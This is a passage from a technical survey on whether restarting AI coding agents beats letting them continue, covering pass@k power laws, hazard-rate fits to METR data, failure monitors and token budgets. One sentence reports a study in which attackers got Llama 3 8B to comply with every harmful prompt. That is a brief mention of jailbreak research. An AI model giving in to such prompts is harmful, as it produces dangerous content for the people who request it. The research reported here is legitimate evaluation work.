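Populations A and B have identical pooled curves, so log-log plots, Hill estimates and competing-event curves computed from them are also identical. But with 20M tokens per task, restarting every 1M tokens raises success from 50% to 99.9% in A and lowers it to 30% in B. Running more tasks would make the pooled curve more precise but would not help tell the two populations apart.

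Running each task twice would quickly distinguish A from B. In B, two 20M runs of the same task always have the same outcome. In A, one succeeds and the other fails half the time, so the chance of seeing matching outcomes on all ten of ten tasks is only $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%.

Real agents fall between these extremes, and several results put them some way towards B. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result from a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts. If every task had that same 61% chance, GPT-4o would succeed eight times in a row only 1.9% of the time, but the measured figure was 25%.

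These comparisons concern whether an attempt succeeds, not how long it takes to succeed. An agent might succeed on only half its attempts at a task yet use about the same number of tokens each time it succeeds. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runtimes did vary little within a task.

### Power laws in the number of attempts

Differences between tasks can also be confused with luck when the horizontal axis shows attempts instead of tokens. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Each attempt was a complete agent run.

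If every bug had a 15.9% chance per attempt, ten attempts would solve 82% and 250 would solve practically all of them. The actual curve rose far more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly followed

$$\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. Once most problems are solved, $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ is close to the share still unsolved, so that share falls approximately as a power of $k$.

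If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern problem by problem, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models give harmful answers. They showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems with different values of $p$.

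The Beta distribution gives a convenient way to see this. It describes a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the per-task success probabilities follow it, the average share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

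for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. If $\alpha=0.3$, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of unsolved tasks.

When $\alpha=\beta=1$, every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the formula becomes $1/(k+1)$. One attempt solves half the tasks, nine solve 90%, and 99 solve 99%. If every task had a 50% chance instead, nine attempts would solve 99.8%. The difference comes from the hardest tasks, because after $k$ attempts most unsolved tasks have a success probability of about $1/k$ or less.

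Differences in difficulty between tasks also make the chance of success fall from one attempt to the next. If all success probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common across tasks, the first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds half the time. After eight failures, the ninth attempt has a 10% chance. The chance falls because a task that an agent has failed eight times is probably hard. This happens even when no task becomes harder and no attempt gets stuck.

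Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the Beta distribution is not essential. If the density of success probabilities near zero is roughly $Cp^{b-1}$, then the share of unsolved tasks is approximately

$$\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$ when $p$ is small. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ requires such a density near zero. One model supplied a useful exception. The attackers eventually got Llama 3 8B to comply with every harmful prompt, so it had no group of almost impossible prompts, and its failures fell faster than any power law.

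A heavy tail in the number of attempts is therefore evidence about tasks. It doesn't show whether attempts get stuck, because the count records only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Differences between tasks can also produce a heavy tail in runtimes. If every task has a constant solving hazard but the hazards vary between tasks in a suitable way, the pooled runtimes follow a power law even though restarts wouldn't help on any task.

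### Predicting success after many attempts

Estimating pass@1,000 without running 1,000 attempts per task requires extrapolation. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested ways to do this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, using problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes worked badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. Another is that the curve may not follow its final power law until $k$ is far beyond the observed range.

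They did better by fitting a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem and giving more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. Extra attempts are most useful on those problems, because distinguishing a 25% chance of success per attempt from a 75% chance has little effect on a prediction for 1,000 attempts. Their method assumes fresh, independent attempts, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from earlier failures.

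Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that the pooled success counts from $n$ attempts per task determine pass@k up to $k=n$ but usually not beyond, however many tasks there are. For example, if each task gets one attempt and half succeed, every task might have a 50% chance of success, which would make pass@2 75%. Or half the tasks might always succeed and half always fail, which would make it 50%. A power-law exponent fitted to such data therefore depends partly on the assumed curve.

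They measured how much this matters using the attempts recorded by Brown and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of percentages consistent with the pattern of successes in only 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
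| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, so a real evaluation with 16 attempts would be even less certain. The attempt count works like a token cap, because after 16 failures we can't tell whether a task needs 100 attempts, 10,000 or infinitely many.

A curve that fits well can make good predictions, but its assumptions may fail badly on a particular benchmark. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found that a fitted Beta distribution underestimated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. Almost all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the other problems gave little indication that one would be this hard.

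### The same dispute on the human clock

METR's time-horizon data have led to a parallel argument about the failure hazard. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of going fatally wrong in each minute of human-equivalent task length. If $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the success rate on tasks of human length $h$ is then

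$$p(h) = 2^{-h/H}.$$

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, as if the agent had to complete two tasks of the original length in a row, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

A constant hazard fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, and also pointed out that a mixture of people with different constant hazards would produce the same slow decline.

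Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6 for most, and was 0.37 for humans. A value below 1 implies that the failure hazard falls as a task goes on, if the curve describes a single process. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result and abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differed greatly for easy tasks, with the Weibull giving a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. The data were not enough to choose between them, just as runs cut off by a token cap are consistent with several possible tails.

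Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proved that neither curve can show a falling failure hazard. METR's curve has the form

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+(h/H)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the chance of success on a task is $\exp[-Z(h/s)^k]$, where $Z$ varies from task to task and $s$ sets the time scale. The failure hazard within a task falls if $k<1$, is constant if $k=1$ and rises if $k>1$. Zhao showed that a suitable spread of $Z$ can produce METR's curve for any $k \ge \beta$. A curve with $\beta=0.8$ is therefore consistent with a falling, constant or rising hazard, as is a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. In one simulation where every task had a constant failure hazard, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53.

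### What two runs reveal

Repeated runs provide the missing information. If two runs on a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is $\exp[-2Z(h/s)^k]$. Averaging over tasks gives

$$p_2(h) = p\left(2^{1/k}h\right).$$

With a constant failure hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. With a rising hazard, the two one-hour successes are more likely than the single two-hour success, and with a falling hazard they are less likely. If the agent either always solves a task or never does, a second run has the same result as the first, so $p_2(h)=p(h)$.

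Zhao applied this to two METR data releases. For GPT-5 in the older release, the 50% horizon was 121 minutes and the estimate of $1/k$ was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54). The estimated horizon for succeeding twice is therefore about 98 minutes, compared with 60 if the failure hazard were constant. All five leading models in that release had intervals below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. In the main analyses of both releases, no model had an interval entirely above 1, so these analyses gave no evidence of the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord had inferred.

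That conclusion assumes that the spread of task difficulty does not change with task length, that METR's curve has the right form, and that separate runs are independent. Runs launched together may share problems, such as a faulty server, which would make their results agree more often and falsely suggest a rising hazard. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, but other shared causes may remain, and five models is a small sample.

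Results from the newer release are less clear. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of them had intervals below 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks whose human times were measured from actual attempts, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 1.

We can interpret $k$ as a hazard within a task only if we assume that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. A value above 1 could instead mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao concludes that telling these interpretations apart requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

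None of this shows whether the solving hazard falls, because an agent that makes more fatal mistakes on longer tasks may still succeed at a steady rate per token on any one of them. But the method still applies, and one difficulty disappears because a run of 20M tokens also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 1M, 2M or 10M. Each task can therefore supply data at every budget up to the cap, provided the agent doesn't behave differently when it expects a larger budget.

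### Fitting a Markov chain to agent runs

Another approach is to model what happens inside a run. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, groups an agent's steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. It then counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. If $\pi$ describes the starting state, the matrix $Q$ holds the chances of moving between working states, and $r$ holds the chance of succeeding from each state, then the probability of success within $d$ steps is

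$$F(d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\pi Q^t r.$$

The simplest chain has one working state. If each step has a 2% chance of success and a 1% chance of fatal failure, the cumulative success rate reaches 52% after 50 steps and levels off at 67%. A run that is still going always has a 2% chance of success at the next step. A chain with more states can represent getting stuck, for example with a retry state that nearly always leads back to itself. But in any chain with finitely many states, the probability that a run is still going must eventually fall exponentially. The model can therefore imitate a power law over a limited range, but it rules out a truly heavy tail by construction.

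TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions of successful runs' times. The Akaike information criterion checks whether the next state depends on more than the current one, with a penalty for the extra parameters. Both tests are necessary, since on 15 simulated datasets where the next state depended on the previous two, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the fitted chains and the Akaike criterion rejected all of them.

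All seven chains in the main validation passed. The researchers generated those runs from Markov chains and added noise, so the result shows only that the method can recover a chain when one exists.

The test of success times also can't separate populations A and B, because in both, 60% of successful runs finish at 1M tokens and 40% at 20M. The paper offers a better check, which is to compare how often repeated runs all succeed with how often they would if runs were independent. For two runs of 20M tokens, the expected rate under independence is 25%. The actual rate is 25% in A and 50% in B.

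### Data that would settle the question

The most useful test compares restarting with continuing, task by task. Suppose the choice is between two attempts with a cutoff of $c$ and one attempt with a cutoff of $2c$. Restarting leaves fewer tasks unsolved if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-F_{\text{task}}(c))^2\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[1-F_{\text{task}}(2c)\right],$$

where both averages are over tasks. The left side is the chance that two independent runs on the same task are both unsolved at $c$, so anyone with two runs per task can estimate it without fitting a curve. With $c=10$M, the two sides are 49% and 50% in population A, where restarting and continuing are about equally good. In population B they are 70% and 50%, so continuing is much better.

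Two runs per task are enough to evaluate one restart. Evaluating a policy of twenty short attempts requires either twenty runs per task, for the reason Singh and Singh give, or an assumption about how success probabilities vary. This evaluation doesn't require a heavy-tail test. Twenty runs would also begin to show whether the solving hazard declines on individual tasks, although a detailed curve for each task would need 100 or more runs.

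This need not use more tokens than existing evaluations. One AISI evaluation allowed five runs of up to 50M tokens on each of 107 tasks, for a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens. The same budget would allow 20 runs of 20M tokens on 66 tasks, which would provide much more information about each task but cover fewer of them.

The experimenters would need to check for a correct solution after every action, as Jain and Vedam did, and record whether each failed run stopped on its own or reached the cap. They should choose cutoffs on one half of the runs and measure the benefit on the other half, because the cutoff that looks best in a small sample is partly due to luck. They should also spread runs of the same task over different days, so that a temporary fault doesn't affect them all.

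Researchers could continue a random sample of the capped runs with a much larger budget to separate late successes from runs that would never succeed. If none of 20 continued runs succeeds, the chance that a capped run would succeed within the larger budget is probably below 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Signs of confusion in an agent's behavior are a weaker substitute for these data. Khanal and colleagues looked for sudden increases in disorder in the sequence of tools an agent used, and detected these "meltdowns" in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models they tested. Their measure rises when an agent switches erratically between tools, but it is zero when the agent calls the same tool repeatedly, an obvious way to be stuck. Even a perfect detector would show only that the current attempt is going badly, and whether to restart also depends on how often a fresh attempt at that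 task succeeds.

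## Do restarts beat letting an agent continue?

Several research teams made this comparison in 2026, mostly on coding agents and mostly by replaying runs they already had. To simulate a clean restart, they cut one recorded attempt short and replaced the rest with another recorded attempt at the same task. This shows what a fresh start would have achieved if attempts are independent. In the largest of these replays, restarting was almost always worse than continuing. Smaller studies found gains from restarting, including one gain from restarts that kept the stopped run's edits.

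### Restarts in 147,000 recorded runs

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 147,002 public runs of coding agents on real software issues. The runs cover four combinations of model and agent software, with repeated attempts at many of the issues. Whether an attempt succeeded depended mostly on the issue. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between issues, was between 0.71 and 0.82. A value of 1 would mean that all attempts at the same issue ended the same way.

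The researchers then asked whether the beginning of a run predicts how it will end. Their main decision point came after 20,000 tokens of transcript, counting each message only once, unlike AISI's totals. In the largest dataset, the agent had run a test in 88% of the runs still active at that point and had edited code in 33%.

A predictor's AUC is the share of pairs, each with one successful and one failed run, in which it gives the successful run the better score. Random guessing gives 0.50. For pairs drawn from the whole of the largest dataset, the issue description alone gave an AUC of 0.57, and adding counts of the agent's early actions raised it to 0.61. When both runs in a pair attempted the same task, the AUC was about 0.50. A small language model trained on matched successes and failures also scored 0.50 on 32,406 attempts, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51.

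A monitor can have a high AUC across tasks even if it can't tell which attempts at the same task will succeed. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same task reached an AUC of 0.97 across all tasks, but its within-task AUC was exactly 0.50 because it gave every attempt at a task the same score. Some information about the attempt itself appears later in the run. The within-task AUC rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, but by then only 23% of runs were still going.

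Srinivasan and colleagues stopped runs at 20,000 tokens and gave each replacement the rest of a shared cap, so a cap of 75,000 left 55,000 tokens for the replacement. One policy restarted the half of the active runs with the lowest scores, and another restarted the same number at random. The table gives the percentage of starting attempts that led to a solution.

| Agent and model | Continue | Restart lowest-scoring half | Restart a random half |
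|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |

Continuing also used fewer tokens with SWE-agent, at 68,100 per starting attempt compared with 69,900 for restarting the lowest-scoring half. The researchers repeated the comparison across 224 configurations, which included four token caps from 30,000 to 100,000 and seven stopping thresholds. In 216 of them, continuing had a higher success rate or used fewer tokens, and was no worse on the other measure. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per attempt.

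These caps leave very little room for a restart to work. The 75,000-token cap alone cut SWE-agent's success rate from about 47% to 29%, which means many runs could not finish even once. With caps of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, more than 90% of runs needed more tokens than were left after a stop. In the earlier examples where restarts helped, the budgets all had room for at least two useful attempts.

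A larger budget would not fix this policy, though. Without the cap, the choice of which runs to restart hardly mattered. Replacing one attempt with another at the same task leaves the average chance of success unchanged and wastes the 20,000 tokens already used. To benefit from a larger budget, a policy has to make more attempts or choose better which ones to stop.

### Choosing tasks and choosing attempts

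In the two Qwen3.5 settings, the monitor's restarts did better than random ones by up to 2 percentage points, which is surprising because the monitor cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. Srinivasan and colleagues explain the difference by splitting it into two parts.

Let $C_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ would solve its task within the cap when left alone, and 0 if not. Let $G_i$ be the average success of the other attempts at that task within the remaining budget. Restarting attempt $i$ then changes its expected success by $v_i = G_i - C_i$. Let $D_i$ be the chance that the monitor's policy stops attempt $i$, minus the chance that the random policy stops it. The difference between the two success rates is the average of $D_i v_i$ over all $N$ starting attempts, which equals

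$$\underbrace{\sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\bar D_t\,\bar v_t}_{\text{choosing tasks}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_{i \in t}(D_i-\bar D_t)(v_i-\bar v_t)}_{\text{choosing attempts}}.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of attempts at task $t$ still running at the decision point, and a bar means the average over those attempts. The first sum is positive if the monitor stops attempts more often on tasks where restarting does less harm. The second is positive if, within a task, it stops the attempts that most need replacing.

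For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are impossible. On an easy task, continuing succeeds 80% of the time and restarting with the reduced budget succeeds 50% of the time. Compared with always continuing, a policy that restarts a random half of attempts loses 15 points on the easy tasks and nothing on the impossible ones, or 7.5 points overall. A monitor that restarts only attempts at impossible tasks loses nothing, so it beats the random policy by 7.5 points, all from the first sum. Never restarting does just as well as the monitor and uses fewer tokens.

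In the real results, choosing tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points that the monitor gained over random restarts with SWE-agent. Across the four settings, choosing attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. A monitor's gain over random restarts is therefore weak evidence for restarting, and the comparison that matters is with letting the agent continue.

### What a failure alarm is worth

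Jain and Vedam derive a formula for the value of an alarm that triggers a clean restart. The formula applies to one task at one decision point. Let $q$ be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued, and $p$ the chance that a new attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The alarm stops a share $\tau$ of the attempts that would have failed and a share $\phi$ of those that would have succeeded.

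If the alarm stops an attempt that would have failed, the chance of success rises from 0 to $p$. If it stops one that would have succeeded, the chance falls from 1 to $p$, a loss of $1-p$. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives the change in the success rate:

$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p \;-\; q\,\phi\,(1-p).$$

Suppose half of attempts would succeed, and the alarm flags 90% of the attempts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, so that $q=0.5$, $\tau=0.9$ and $\phi=0.1$. The formula becomes $G = 0.5p - 0.05$. At the same 90% accuracy, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a new attempt cannot succeed in the remaining budget, makes no difference if it has a 10% chance, and raises the success rate by 35 points if it has an 80% chance.

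The formula also shows what happens with an alarm that has no information about the attempt. It then stops successes and failures equally often, so $\tau=\phi=a$ and the gain reduces to

$$G = a\,(p-q).$$

Such an alarm helps only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one with the same remaining budget. Early in a run this will often be false, because the agent has already read some of the code and would have to read it again after a restart.

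The formula can be badly wrong when applied to a mixture of tasks. Suppose attempts have a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and an alarm stops every attempt at a hard task and none at an easy one. Across all tasks, the alarm stops 90% of the attempts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, as in the example above. New attempts succeed half the time on average, so the formula predicts a gain of 20 percentage points. The real gain is zero, because each restart replaces an attempt that has a 10% chance of success with another that has the same chance. For this reason, Jain and Vedam recommend estimating the values for each task before averaging.

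Even a perfect alarm can gain at most $(1-q)p$. We can combine this limit with the intraclass correlation $\rho$. If the new attempt has the full original budget, $p$ equals $q$ on each task. With an average success rate of $m$, the average limit over tasks is then

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = m(1-m)(1-\rho).$$

For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, $m$ is about 0.47 and $\rho$ about 0.77, so a perfect alarm followed by one free, full-length restart would add roughly 6 points. If all tasks had the same chance of success, it would add 25 points. The gain is smaller because the same tasks tend to keep failing.

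### A cutoff that worked on seven bugs

An alarm can be as simple as a time limit. Jain and Vedam tested fixed cutoffs on the recorded runs from the seven SymPy bugs described earlier, allowing 30 model calls in total across attempts. A cutoff of 16 calls leaves 14 for a second attempt. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the calculated success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, a gain of 2.3 points with a 95% interval from 0 to 6.9. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same cutoff lowered it from 68.6% to 26.3%. Most DeepSeek runs were still unsolved at call 16.

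Luna's whole gain came from a single failed attempt. On one bug, four attempts succeeded within 9 calls and the fifth was still unsolved at call 16, so restarting the fifth would have had an estimated four-in-five chance of success. That attempt was one of five on one of seven bugs, so restarting it raises Luna's estimated average success rate by $\tfrac{1}{7}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\times\tfrac{4}{5}$, or 2.3 points. When Jain and Vedam chose the cutoff on six bugs and tested it on the seventh, restarts lowered Luna's average success rate by 7.3 points.

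They then kept the 16-call cutoff unchanged and collected Luna runs on 12 new bugs. On seven of them, all 35 attempts succeeded by call 15, so the cutoff never applied. The other five were chosen for difficulty. Only one of their 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and the cutoff would have stopped it. Over all 19 bugs, the success rate was 68.2% with the cutoff and 68.4% without.

The study's 194 runs are too few to show when to restart on any particular bug. Jain and Vedam compared restarting with continuing at six points in the runs, which gave 103 comparisons with at least one unfinished attempt. None was significant under a strict test that corrects for the number of comparisons. That test requires 90 failures in a row to show that the chance of success is below 10%.

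One kind of restart did help on four hard bugs. With 60 calls available, two 30-call attempts had a 9% chance of solving the task, compared with 5% for one 60-call attempt. But letting each run continue until it ended on its own, and only then starting a new one, also gave a 9% chance. All the benefit came from using the calls left over when runs ended early, and none from interrupting runs.

### Restarts that keep the edits

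A stopped coding run may have found the right file or written half of the fix. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new attempt can use that work. They trained a small monitor to estimate a run's chance of failure from the issue and the run's last eight steps. The training data included final outcomes and how many of the failing tests each intermediate version of the code had fixed.

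When the monitor raises an alarm, the system starts a new conversation with the original code. The new attempt can inspect the stopped run's edits and switch them on or off. Its instructions describe the edits as unverified work from a stopped attempt. The system leaves out the old conversation because the researchers had noticed that written summaries of it led new attempts to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

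The table gives success rates in percent on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per issue. The right-hand columns use an alarm threshold set to stop at most 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| Model | No restart | Clean restart, 10% limit | With edits, 10% limit | Clean restart, 25% limit | With edits, 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2 | 50.8 | 52.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
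| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 71.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The percentages for Qwen3.6-27B imply that the monitor stopped 194 of the 500 runs at the 25% limit. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Clean restarts rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, a net gain of one run. Restarts with edits rescued 33 failures and lost only 7 successes, a net gain of 26. Of the 25 additional successes over clean restarts, 15 came from runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, where the new attempt could usually pick up the edits and finish.

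These results also show that the tasks varied widely in difficulty. New clean attempts succeeded 20% of the time after a correct alarm and 72% of the time after a false one. These rates would have been about the same if the tasks had been equally hard and the alarm had only separated bad attempts from good ones.

The comparison with continuing does not control for token use, because each new attempt had a full budget. For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% limit, total token use rose by 44% for restarts with edits and 18% for clean restarts. Restarts with edits use more tokens partly because the system lets the stopped run finish the edit it is working on. When the system instead cut the run off immediately, the share of would-be successes that the restart failed to recover rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

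A user with a reliable verifier could do without the alarm by letting all 500 runs finish and then retrying the 167 that failed. If a fifth of those retries succeeded, as they did after correct alarms, that would solve 33 more tasks without interrupting any successful run. Wang and colleagues' method is therefore most useful when the final answer can't be checked.

Keeping state doesn't always help. In a live experiment on the four hard bugs, Jain and Vedam gave Luna a new conversation at the point where invalid replies would normally have ended the run, but kept its edits in place. The new conversation contained the original issue and a short list of the changed files. None of 20 treated attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 untreated ones, and the average cost rose by 57%. The agent had to start from its old edits, which may have been wrong, and it almost never solved these bugs anyway.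 Jain and Vedam also merged pairs of failed fixes for the same bug, and none of the 19 combinations they tested passed.

### Finding the point where a run goes wrong

A run may already have gone wrong early on, even though monitors can't tell the early parts of failed and successful runs apart. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the prefix value, which is the chance of success from a given step with the remaining budget. They took a failed run, rebuilt the exact state of the computer after that step, and let the agent continue from there many times with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeeded was their estimate. Plotting the prefix value over a whole run took 331 continuations on average.

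Across 47 failed runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, the largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and the number of successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32. All 47 runs reached a point, in many cases well before the end, after which the chance of success stayed below 15%.

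So agents do get stuck, in that an attempt can lose its chance of success long before it ends. This is hard for a monitor to detect because the step where it happens usually looks ordinary. In 81% of cases, that step only read something, as did 75% of all steps. The step's exact location is also uncertain, since the method found the correct step only 28% of the time in simulations.

Shen and colleagues defined a restart point as the first step at which a new attempt with the remaining budget is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the policy never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. They also ran 240 new attempts with the budgets left at the restart points of 30 runs. Of these attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with a 26% chance of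 success if the original runs had continued from the same points.

Methods that used less computation to choose the restart point lowered the calculated success rate. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 7 points. Four leading language models read the runs and marked the first mistake, and restarting there lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The two newest models marked a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

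The 13-point gain applies only to tasks the agent sometimes solves. Of 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in all eight runs and 28 in none. Only 21 had between two and six successes, and all the measured runs came from those 21. A gain of 13 points on 14% of tasks is less than 2 points across all 150. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the gain on the affected tasks was 5 points.

This method is useful as a benchmark for monitors. It shows that a signal exists within individual attempts and roughly how much a restart policy could gain by detecting it. The method isn't practical for deciding when to restart, because an agent with a 44% chance per attempt will almost certainly solve the task within the 331 attempts it uses.

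### Stopping without trying again

Another option is to stop a run that looks hopeless and abandon the task. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small monitors to do this based on a run's three most recent steps, starting at step 5. They replayed one recorded run per task and calculated the cost per task still solved.

Let $g$ be the share of the original spending that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same spending, and $r$ the share of successes that the monitor stops by mistake. The new cost per solve, divided by the old one, is

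$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}.$$

This is below 1 only if $g > m + r$, so the savings must exceed the monitoring overhead and the lost successes combined.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Change in cost per solve | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
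| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

The third row shows how cost per solve can make a policy look better than it is. Spending fell by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks also fell, from 144 to 104. That trade makes sense for someone with a long list of interchangeable tasks, but not for someone who needs those particular tasks done. The researchers chose the threshold to lose no more than 5% of successes, but it lost 28% here because they had set it using runs from a different benchmark.

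Better failure prediction can still raise the cost per solve. Claude Opus 5 best predicted failure on the Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.56 for the small monitor. Using it avoided 16% of the agent's costs, but its checks added 45%, so each solve cost 35% more.

Liang and colleagues ran each task only once, so they cannot tell whether their monitor detects bad attempts or hard tasks. The distinction matters less for a policy that never retries, because giving up on hard tasks does lower the cost per solve. Srinivasan and colleagues object that if a monitor detects only difficulty, filtering out the hard tasks before starting them would be cheaper.

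### One long run or several short ones

The same choice arises before any run begins, when someone decides how to divide a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's recorded runs to compare one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped most on HealthBench and HLE, where the agent answers questions without tools. It helped least on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where the agent works on a computer that keeps its files from one step to the next. The pattern was the same whether they scored an agent's first answer, its last or its best.

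The success curves partly explain this. HealthBench scores level off very early, so a long run gained little from most of its budget. In the benchmarks that give the agent a working computer, a new run has to repeat the setup and exploration before it can make progress.

Competitive programming is an extreme case, because the whole problem fits in one prompt and there is nothing to explore. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, spending up to $2 on each. They compared repeated, independent model calls with one run of a coding agent and three agent runs at a third of the budget each. The independent calls solved more problems at every level of spending. They also solved more for the same number of calls, so the higher cost of the agent's longer prompts was not the only reason.

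Their explanation uses a simple measure of value for money. Suppose one try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A budget of $B$ pays for $B/c$ tries, and the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^{B/c} = \exp\left(-B \cdot \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}\right).$$

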